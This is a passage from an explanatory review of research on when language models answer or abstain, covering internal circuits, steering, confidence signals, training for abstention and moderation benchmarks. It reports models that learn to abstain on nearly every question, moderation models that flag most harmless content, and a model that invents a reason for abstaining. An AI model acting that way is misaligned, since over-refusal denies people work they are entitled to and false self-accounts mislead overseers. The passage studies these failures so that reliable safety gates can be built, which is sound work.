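Part of the problem is where each model's margin crosses zero. Qwen 3.5 9B leaned towards answering 11% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 45% of the answerable ones. For Ministral 14B, the figures were 36% and 9%. A hospital could reduce the more dangerous error, answering an unanswerable question, by requiring a margin well above zero before the model answers, but this would lead to more escalations.

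### Locating the circuit

To find out where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues use the fact that a transformer, the usual design for language models, builds its internal state by addition. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes the state at a single position. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits from the final total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum:

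$$\Delta = \kappa + v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_K$$

Here v₁ is what the first component adds to the margin, and κ is the sum of the terms that come from no component. The sum is exact only if the rescaling before the last step stays fixed. On one unanswerable question, the late layers of Qwen 3.5 4B pushed towards abstaining, but a margin of 3.25 in favour of answering remained, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining one.

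The researchers then put an adjustable gate on each of 72 to 87 candidate components per model. A gate multiplies its component's output by a number between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once while pushing every gate open and once while pushing every gate closed.

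Gates on irrelevant components close under pressure to close and open under pressure to open. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite pressure to open. These components form the commit–abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and blocks. The circuit's contributions alone give the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

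The two names are imprecise because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. In an example from the paper, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, even though it pushes towards answering in both cases.

Removing components also had mixed effects. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining, but in four of the ten models the second change was more common. Removing the commitment-promoting components also changed more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). It lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, so these components seem to help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions as well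 as push it to answer.

The order of the contributions suggests why models answer when they should abstain. Through the first 80% of the layers, the running total moves towards answering, even on unanswerable questions where the model eventually abstains. On those questions, the total then drops sharply. When the model wrongly answers, the total keeps rising through about 90% of the layers, and the later drop is too small to make the margin negative.

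Strengthening the late correction by multiplying the outputs of abstention-promoting components by up to 3 cut the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which it abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. With a factor of 1,000, most of the improvement disappeared. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components are too weak to guarantee abstention by themselves, although a factor of 1,000 puts the network in states it would never reach in normal use.

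### Reading the circuit directly

If the final margin loses information that the components carry separately, a classifier that uses the components should do better than the margin. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components for half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They compared it with several other detectors. HaloScope and HaMI classify the hidden states of an answer the model has generated, and MERA uses linear probes trained to predict the model's errors. The table gives averages over the ten models.

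| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 55% |
| MERA | 0.63 | 61% |
| HaloScope | 0.71 | 67% |
| Margin, abstaining below zero | 0.78 | 69% |
| Classifier on random components outside the circuit | 0.76 | 69% |
| HaMI | 0.84 | 79% |
| Classifier on the circuit | 0.86 | 81% |

The classifier's accuracy was 12.2 points higher than the margin's. Some of that gain may come from the threshold, because the researchers set the classifier's using labelled questions but left the margin's at zero. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and still rose by 8.2 points, so the components carry information that the margin loses. A simple logistic regression on the same components was 10.6 points more accurate than the margin, which suggests most of this information is easy to extract.

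Most of the classifier's improvement over the margin came from answering more of the answerable questions, so the gain for a safety gate is smaller than the overall error rate suggests. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Since half of the questions were unanswerable, an overall error rate of 18.6% implies that the classifier still let through about 24.5% of those, compared with 29.6% for the margin. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but with an AUROC of 0.86 it would also escalate many orders that the model could handle.

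On two datasets it had not seen in training, the classifier beat the margin for all 12 models tested, including one with 27 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. The average gain was 6.9 points. On SelfAware, a set of questions, some of which have no definitive answer, the classifier was right 73 to 80% of the time.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

Nguyen and colleagues used questions that no one could answer, but a question about a new drug has an answer that the model may lack. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is closer to this case. The researchers turned 1,000 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of which was always correct. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B in four phases, but used only Gemma in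 the third. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that already abstained more often.

In phase 1, each model had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled probability of that option and used a separate prompt to get the model's stated confidence. In phase 2, they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned the models that some questions might have no right answer.

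| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |

The indifference point is the phase 1 confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. The researchers estimated it by logistic regression. If confidence is the only predictor, the chance of abstaining is

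$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C)}}$$

where C is confidence, and the chance is one half when C = −β₀/β_C. GPT-4o's figure of 77% depends on which other predictors the regression includes. The paper's coefficients for confidence alone, 2.746 and −4.871, put the point at about 56%.

In a regression predicting GPT-4o's abstentions from confidence, question difficulty, topic and how easily a search could find relevant text, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any other predictor. This is good evidence that abstention follows confidence, but it doesn't show that the model abstains on the right questions. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

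### Steering Gemma

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have a common cause, so in phase 3 the researchers changed Gemma's internal state to see how its answers changed. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them the best option was far more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 it was only slightly more probable. They subtracted the second group's average internal state from the first group's to get a direction. Then, on 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this direction to the internal state or subtracted it, without changing the model's weights.

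Steering strongly affected how often Gemma abstained. The abstention rate was about 28% without steering, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 53.7% when Gemma answered 93% of the questions to 59.2% when it answered 33.5%. Steering therefore did little to limit Gemma's answers to questions it would get right.

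A mediation analysis splits an effect into the routes by which it could have occurred. The researchers considered two. Steering might move probability from the abstention option to the four answers, or it might change how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They multiplied the effect of steering on each route by that route's effect on abstention and compared the product with the total:

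| Route | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Probability moves between abstaining and answering | −0.55 | 67% |
| The rule for a given confidence changes | −0.22 | 26% |
| Total effect of steering | −0.82 | |

(The shares needn't add up to 100%, because the regression is not linear.)

The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence. However, their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always wrote the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when that probability exceeded those of the other four options. The measure will therefore explain much of the change in abstention almost by definition. The steering direction has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how probable abstaining was. The experiment shows that a direction inside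 Gemma controls abstention, but it gives weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence in the answer.

### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the prompt told each model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the phase 1 confidence and the threshold affected abstention about equally, whereas the small open models in Moon's experiments had barely responded to the threshold.

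The models still didn't follow the rule closely. The fitted regression gives the threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer and abstain as 1.80 times its confidence minus 97.6. At 80% confidence, this threshold is about 46%, although the instruction permits an answer at any threshold below 80%. The equivalent thresholds were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. The models also switched from answering to abstaining gradually. At a fixed confidence, the threshold had to rise by about 62 points to raise GPT-4o's chance of abstaining from 27% to 73%.

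With the original wording of the instruction, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

### Two partial readings of one internal state

For all four models, option probability and stated confidence each helped predict abstention even when the regression already included the other. The two were only moderately correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43. For GPT-4o in phase 2, the regression's pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.153 with option probability alone, 0.148 with stated confidence alone and 0.215 with both. Stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention even though it was worse than option probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.53 to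 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75.

To find out where option probability and stated confidence come from, the researchers trained linear probes on Gemma's internal state at the last token before the answer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. The best probes explained 58% of the variation in option probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Once the regression included the internal state, each measure improved the prediction of the other only negligibly. The researchers conclude that both measures are lossy readouts, meaning that each preserves only part of the information in the internal state.

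Much of the lost information seems to concern whether the model will abstain, which fits Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence partly tracks commitment. After the researchers removed what the two confidence measures could explain, the internal state from phase 1 still predicted abstention in phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.77. This is surprising because phase 1 did not offer abstention as an option. The internal state predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for option probability. A hospital that used this kind of probe instead of the probability of SAFE would be better able to predict whether the model would abstain, but not whether its answer was correct.

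Nguyen and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their classifier found extra information about whether a question was answerable. The two studies used different training labels. A missing document may be easy to detect in the model's internal state, while a false memory of an obscure fact may be hard to distinguish from a true one. A question about an unfamiliar drug could resemble either case.

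### What steering adds to a probe

Nguyen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which linear probes on models' hidden states detected whether questions were answerable, even though the models answered the unanswerable ones. A successful probe shows that an internal state contains information about a label, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may also rely on something else that correlates with the label. If all the unfamiliar drugs in its training data had long names, for example, it could learn to detect long names.

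Steering tests whether the model's output depends on the internal state. If adding a direction to the activations makes the model abstain more, and the researchers changed nothing else, the direction has a causal effect on abstention. That alone doesn't show that the direction represents a lack of support, because adding a constant to the logit for UNKNOWN could also make the model abstain more. A stronger test is whether steering increases abstention mainly on the questions the model shouldn't answer.

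In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of LLaVA 1.6 when it abstained and when it answered. LLaVA 1.6 is a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the internal state as a combination of a few features out of 32,768. They built 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones, for example by pairing a question with the wrong image or removing the right option. They kept the questions that LLaVA handled correctly and looked for features that were more active when it abstained than when it answered, or the reverse.

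While LLaVA reads the prompt, the software strengthens three abstention features and weakens three commitment features. The changes are larger when the abstention features are already active, which should limit the effect on answerable questions. The table gives results on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images, some of them unanswerable.

| Method | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
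|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt that asks the model to abstain if unsure of the evidence | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Constant added to the logit for "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Steering without the sparse autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Accuracy on answerable questions was nearly the same with feature steering as with the added constant, but feature steering produced 7 points more abstention on unanswerable questions. Its effect was therefore more selective than making "Unanswerable" more probable everywhere. The gain is modest, since half of the unanswerable questions still got an answer. The gate may explain part of the gain, because the added constant applied equally to every question.

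The internal features worked better for some reasons to abstain than for others. In another test, MM-UPD, a question counts as a success only if the model answers the normal version and abstains on an altered one. When the image didn't fit the question, feature steering raised success from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method. When the right option was missing from the list, feature steering raised success from 24.6% to 30.2%, but a method based on output probabilities, rejecting answers with a low log-probability, reached 41.3%.

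One feature had separated the training examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, so this unevenness is a reason not to trust a probe's score on its own data. Hasanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in text with Qwen3.5-2B. Features from unanswerable maths problems improved abstention on other maths questions but not on MuSiQue, where Nguyen and colleagues' margin worked well. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs all abstention.

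### Using internal signals in a drug gate

A hospital would need examples with known labels to train a probe or find features to steer. It can label a drug pair as safe or unsafe from the medical literature, but it can't easily label whether the model has a basis for its answer. It could use invented drug names, so that the model is guaranteed to have no information about them, and compare these with well-documented pairs. But a probe might learn to recognise invented names and fail to flag a real drug approved last month. The hospital should therefore test the probe on drugs approved after the model's training data ended.

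The evidence also comes almost entirely from open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, because researchers can't read or change the internal states of closed ones. The DeepMind researchers used GPT-4o for their main analyses but had to switch to Gemma for steering. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the newest closed models have the same late and insufficient correction. A hospital that buys access to such a model can't install a probe, but it can calculate the commit–abstain margin if the interface returns the probabilities of both an answering token and an abstaining one.

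## Training experiments that teach models to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues found that information about whether a question is answerable can be present in a model's components but lost in its final output. A hospital that can't install a classifier on those components could instead use a model trained to express this information in its answers. Researchers have tried to train such models by using a special token, relabelling questions as unknown, and rewarding models for abstaining or for stating their confidence accurately.

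### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token to a model's vocabulary that means only "I don't know" (IDK). They then continued pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of ordinary text. The usual training target gives the correct token a probability of 1. In their version, when the model's most probable token is wrong, the IDK token gets a share λ of the target and the correct token keeps the rest:

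$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

Here p_max is the highest probability the model gave any token. Suppose the correct token is UNSAFE, but the model gave it a probability of 0.12 and gave SAFE 0.60. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.12/0.60) = 0.4. If λ stays fixed during the step, each logit changes in proportion to the target minus the model's probability, which is shown in the last column below.

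| Token | Model's probability | Usual target | New target | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| UNSAFE | 0.12 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.48 |
| IDK | about 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.40 |
| Everything else | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |

For each prompt, the correct token always keeps at least half of the target probability, but IDK can still become the most probable token. Suppose the model cannot distinguish ten prompts that have ten different correct answers. If λ is 0.4 for each prompt, the average target is 0.4 for IDK and 0.06 for each answer.

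However, λ measures how far the correct token's probability trails the leading token's, not how little the model knows. If SAFE and UNSAFE tie for the lead at a low probability, λ is 0 whichever is correct. Ordinary text also has many places where several next words would be acceptable, and Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the method to tokens such as names.

They trained Mistral 7B this way on about a billion tokens and tested it on factual questions rewritten as unfinished sentences. The table shows what share of the model's answers were correct and what share of all questions it answered correctly.

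| Method | TriviaQA, answers given | TriviaQA, all questions | PopQA, answers given | PopQA, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Threshold on first-token probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| IDK token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On PopQA, the last three methods gave almost the same number of right answers, so their error rates can be compared directly. The model with the IDK token answered 5.7% of all questions wrongly, about half the 11.3% for the threshold on the original model's probability. This is good evidence that training can improve on the signal already in the output probabilities. But the share of questions the model answered correctly also fell by 15 points, from 35.5%, and 22% of the answers it gave were wrong. On multiple-choice tests,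 which are closer to the drug gate, it led the threshold by less, 48.8% to 45.0%.

The training was also fragile. Without the cap of one half and the extra penalty for using IDK when the model was right, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK everywhere. Even with both safeguards, training failed on the two smallest models, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters.

### Relabelling wrong answers

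R-Tuning requires fewer resources because it needs only fine-tuning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes how researchers first find the questions the model answers wrongly, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to those and to give the correct answer to the others.

These labels record whether the model answered correctly. When there are only two possible answers, that is a poor measure of whether the model has information about the question. Suppose it has no information about 100 new drug pairs, of which 90 are safe, and answers SAFE every time. The procedure would label the 90 safe pairs SAFE and the 10 unsafe pairs UNKNOWN. The model would then learn to answer SAFE for most unfamiliar pairs. A hospital could avoid this by basing the labels on whether the drugs are new to the model.

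The "I don't know" labels also become outdated, because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) tested this with Llama 3 8B on MMLU by fine-tuning the model on the questions it answered most accurately and with the most certainty. Accuracy rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. Not all of these answers became reliable, but for those that did, a label assigned before fine-tuning would teach the model to withhold an answer it can now give. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuned models abstained too often. In one of them, training only a small set of added weights reduced the problem.

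### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more probable. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this scheme fixes the threshold for answering at 0.5. The drug gate's threshold of 0.99 needs a penalty of 99 for a wrong answer.

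Raising the penalty for wrong answers may not raise the confidence threshold that the model learns. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GRPO, a popular algorithm that normalises each reply's reward by subtracting the average for a group of replies and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 replies abstain, with a reward of 0, and one is wrong, with a reward of −99. The average is −6.19 and the standard deviation is 23.96, so the wrong answer gets a normalised score of −3.87. It would get the same score if the penalty were 1, and a right answer in its place would get +3.87. When answers are this rare, training encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, whatever the penalty.

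A worse failure is a model that abstains on everything. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions from NaturalQuestions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With batches of 64, the smallest size, the model soon abstained on every question. Early in training, most of the groups of replies that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scored above the group's average. Once every reply is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from.

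Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should prevent this. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail. If P is the probability of answering and a logit v controls it, the slopes of the expected reward and the drift penalty with respect to v both contain the factor P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. As the model stops answering, the reward for answering questions it knows weakens, and so does the pull back towards the original model. (*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which rewards a token that stops the model's reasoning, leaves that token out of the drift penalty altogether.)

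Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions where answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 other questions that the model got right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. The median stayed at 1.000 when the difficult questions in the training mixture no longer contributed reward signal, so the model's abstention had spread from those questions to ones it could answer. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the probability of answering also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

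A high probability of UNKNOWN in such a model would be almost no evidence of whether the model had a basis for its answer. However, the researchers built the mixture to meet the conditions of their theorem and tested only one family of models.

### Training without the collapse

Gao and colleagues avoid both the collapse and stale labels by checking during training whether the model can answer each question. Abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one reply in a group is right, and +1 if none is. In the first stage, abstaining earns nothing on half of the questions, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

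This works better for open questions than for a choice between SAFE and UNSAFE. If a model guesses at random between the two, the probability that at least one of eight replies is right is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 0.996, so training would nearly always penalize UNKNOWN on the pairs where the model was guessing.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective instead. They reward success with 1, a safe fallback such as abstaining with c, and an error with 0. Standard methods collapsed into constant fallback in a maze task at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, and also in tests on mathematics and the game Minesweeper. Their replacement, GracefulRL, maximises

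$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where p_S and p_E are the probabilities of success and error. Suppose a model abstains with a probability of 0.98 and succeeds and errs with 0.01 each, and c is 0.4. In a simple softmax over the three outcomes, the upward push on the logit for success is 0.006 under the expected reward and 0.594 under this objective. The logarithm makes the difference, because it falls without limit as success becomes impossible.

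One experiment trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with five values of c, each paired with an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME competition problems, the model made errors on 79.1% of problems with the least cautious instruction and 8.9% with the most cautious, while success fell by only 3.1 points. Even so, success with the most cautious instruction can't have exceeded 17.8%, so at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong. In Minesweeper, where a bad move can't be undone, rewarding the fallback with c at 0.5 raised success from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%.

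The logarithms also change the best policy. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the model maximizes the objective by always answering when q ≥ c and otherwise answering with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). For example, if c is 0.99 and q is 0.90 for a question about an unfamiliar drug pair, the model should answer one time in ten, whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

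Another approach is to require an answer every time, train the model to state its confidence accurately, and let software apply the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, known as the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

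$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so the average penalty is lowest when the model outputs its true chance of being right. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model outputs 0.7 and 0.294 if it outputs 0.99.

The point for a right answer is also necessary. Without it, a model would lose nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, but would lose 0.25 by giving an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stating a confidence of 0.5. When the point is included and the stated confidence q equals the probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so the answer most likely to be right always earns the most. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence but lacks this property. Even with the point for a right answer, the honest 50% answer would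 earn an expected 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, less than the 0 earned by the deliberately wrong one.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that require two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares confidence scores on these questions and on six other datasets.

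| Confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier score | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

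Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and barely affected accuracy, which was 62.1% compared with 63.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But answer-token probabilities without this training ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better, so on familiar questions the training mostly corrected the level of confidence. On the other datasets it also improved the ranking, but the calibration error was 0.21, which is far too high for a gate with a threshold of 0.99.

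Stated confidence may also be too coarse for such a gate. When Arora and colleagues applied the Brier method to Qwen3-1.7B on a set of mathematics problems, the model used only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence could reflect only the base rate for unfamiliar drug pairs rather than how much the model knows about each pair.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

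Most models go through several stages of training after pretraining, even if nobody tries to teach them to abstain. These often include fine-tuning on sample replies, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that the first-token probabilities of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, became more concentrated at each of these stages.

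Accuracy often doesn't rise enough to match the greater concentration of probability, which leaves the model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data by different methods. Fine-tuning on correct answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while preference training and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The training objectives explain the difference. Suppose SAFE is the right answer for 70% of the drug pairs that a model can't tell apart. The usual fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives SAFE a probability of 0.70. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers pushes the probability towards 1, because the average reward is 0.58 when that probability is 0.70 and rises to 0.70 when the model always answers SAFE.

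*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it finds that confidence after reinforcement learning is the most useful for choosing between complete lines of reasoning. But that choice depends on how confidence ranks the options, and the ranking can be right even when confidence is poorly calibrated. After fine-tuning on sample reasoning, confidence was more useful for deciding when to stop reasoning early. A hospital should therefore recalibrate its gate after any further training, even if the new model is more accurate.

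### Transfer to new subjects and formats

A model trained to abstain may learn to do so when it lacks support, or it may learn only to decline the kinds of question it was trained to decline. Testing it on unfamiliar material helps to distinguish the two. Wen and colleagues note that the research conflicts: R-Tuning argues that the skill carries over between tasks, while another study found that it transfers poorly to new subjects and models.

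Gao and colleagues' results suggest that both can happen. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, then tested it on biomedical questions from BioASQ and multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The accuracy figures below count only questions the model answered.

| Method | NaturalQuestions, abstained | Right | BioASQ, abstained | Right | ARC-Challenge, abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
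| Prompt only | 6% | 41% | 0.3% | 56% | 0.3% | 82% |
| R-Tuning | 57% | 57% | 66% | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 54% | 75% | 57% | 91% | 18% | 88% |
| Gao and colleagues' rewards | 41% | 72% | 33% | 86% | 9% | 88% |

On BioASQ, all three trained models abstained much more than the untrained model and were far more accurate when they did answer. They had therefore learned something about their own errors that applied to a new subject. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether a threshold on the untrained model's probabilities would have done as well, so the result doesn't show that training created this information.

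On ARC-Challenge, R-Tuning looks much more like a habit of declining. The model declined 88% of the questions, and the answers it gave were only slightly more accurate than before training. On at least 69% of all the questions, the untrained model answered correctly and the trained model declined. The models trained with rewards adapted to the change much better, perhaps because they learned from their own replies instead of from fixed labels.

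In a wider test by Arora and colleagues on *AbstentionBench*, the training transferred, but only modestly. With the most cautious instruction, their model reached an F1 score of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen3-4B chat model. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions that the model abstained on. Since 44.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the whole set. This comparison is approximate because the published scores are averages over 20 datasets.

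These models' explanations are weak evidence of what triggers abstention. On a coin-counting problem, Arora and colleagues' model wrote that it abstained partly because it couldn't finish "within the time allowed", although the prompt set no time limit.

### New wording and new costs

A change in wording can completely undo learned abstention, as happened when Moon added a request for a short reply. Arora and colleagues' model responded to five levels of caution, but it had seen all five instructions during training. Their tests don't show whether it would respond to a sixth level, a reworded instruction, or a stated penalty of 99.

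If the model is trained to state its confidence, the hospital can adjust the threshold without retraining when the penalties for errors or abstentions change. Che and colleagues recommend this design and give correctness more weight than the Brier score, so that better answers always increase the model's reward. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the design raised coverage from 47% to about 80%, whereas training the model to choose between answering and abstaining had made it stop answering. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state and didn't test whether the model could learn to state it in words.

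Arora and colleagues, by contrast, found that on mathematics GracefulRL gave more correct answers at a given error rate than applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence. A hospital that will always weigh wrong answers against abstentions in the same way might prefer a model trained to abstain with that weighting. If the hospital expects to add new drugs or change the weighting, a separate confidence score is safer, because the hospital can measure the errors at each new threshold before releasing any orders.

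## Studies of models deciding whether something is safe

Most of the training experiments used questions with a factual or mathematical answer. A model used as a safety gate has to make a different kind of judgement, such as whether a post is harmful or whether a robot should carry out an instruction. Researchers have tested models on such decisions in content moderation, medicine and robotics. The moderation and medical tests below use benchmark items with known labels, so wrong verdicts did not affect what was published or how patients were treated. Some robotics experiments let the model's decisions move a physical arm, but only in a laboratory.

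### Flag or do not flag

Content moderation is a safety gate for text. The system lets a message through, blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer. Yibo Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks:

- BeaverTails: prompts with responses, covering many kinds of harm
- XSTest: harmless prompts that look dangerous, and harmful prompts for contrast
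- Ethics: descriptions of moral and immoral actions
- WildGuard: prompts that include attempts to get around a model's safeguards
- Aegis: prompts and conversations labelled under a detailed safety policy
- ToxiChat: offensive and inoffensive dialogue
- ToxiGen: statements about groups of people, many of them hostile without using slurs

About half the items in each set are harmful. Hu prompted the model to choose between (A) flagging the content and (B) not flagging it, and to state its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also calculated token confidence from the probabilities of the two labels, rescaled to sum to one.

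| Model | Harmless content flagged | Harmful content missed | ECE, token confidence | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 |

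Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless content, including a person's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo 2 missed 54% of the harmful content, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

A low average calibration error can hide such failures. OLMo 2 has one of the lowest average errors in the table, but its token confidence had an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Llama 3.1 had the reverse pattern, with 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. A company that chose a moderation model by average calibration could end up with the one that lets through the most harmful content.

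All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, with one temperature per model, reduced the ECE of token confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 to 9.0 for Llama 3.1. At a temperature of 9, a label probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. For Llama 3.1 to have a confidence of 0.99 after scaling, it would have to assign one label about 10¹⁸ times the probability of the other before scaling. As in the drug example, scaling did not change the ranking of items by confidence.

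Stated confidence was better calibrated than token confidence for every model, but token confidence was better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. The ranking matters more for deciding which items a person should review. When Hu sent the half of the items with the lowest token confidence to a reviewer, the error rate fell from 13.6% overall to 4.4% on the remaining half for Qwen2.5 32B, from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2. Even the lowest of these rates is more than four times the drug gate's 1% limit, and reaching it required a person to check half of the content.

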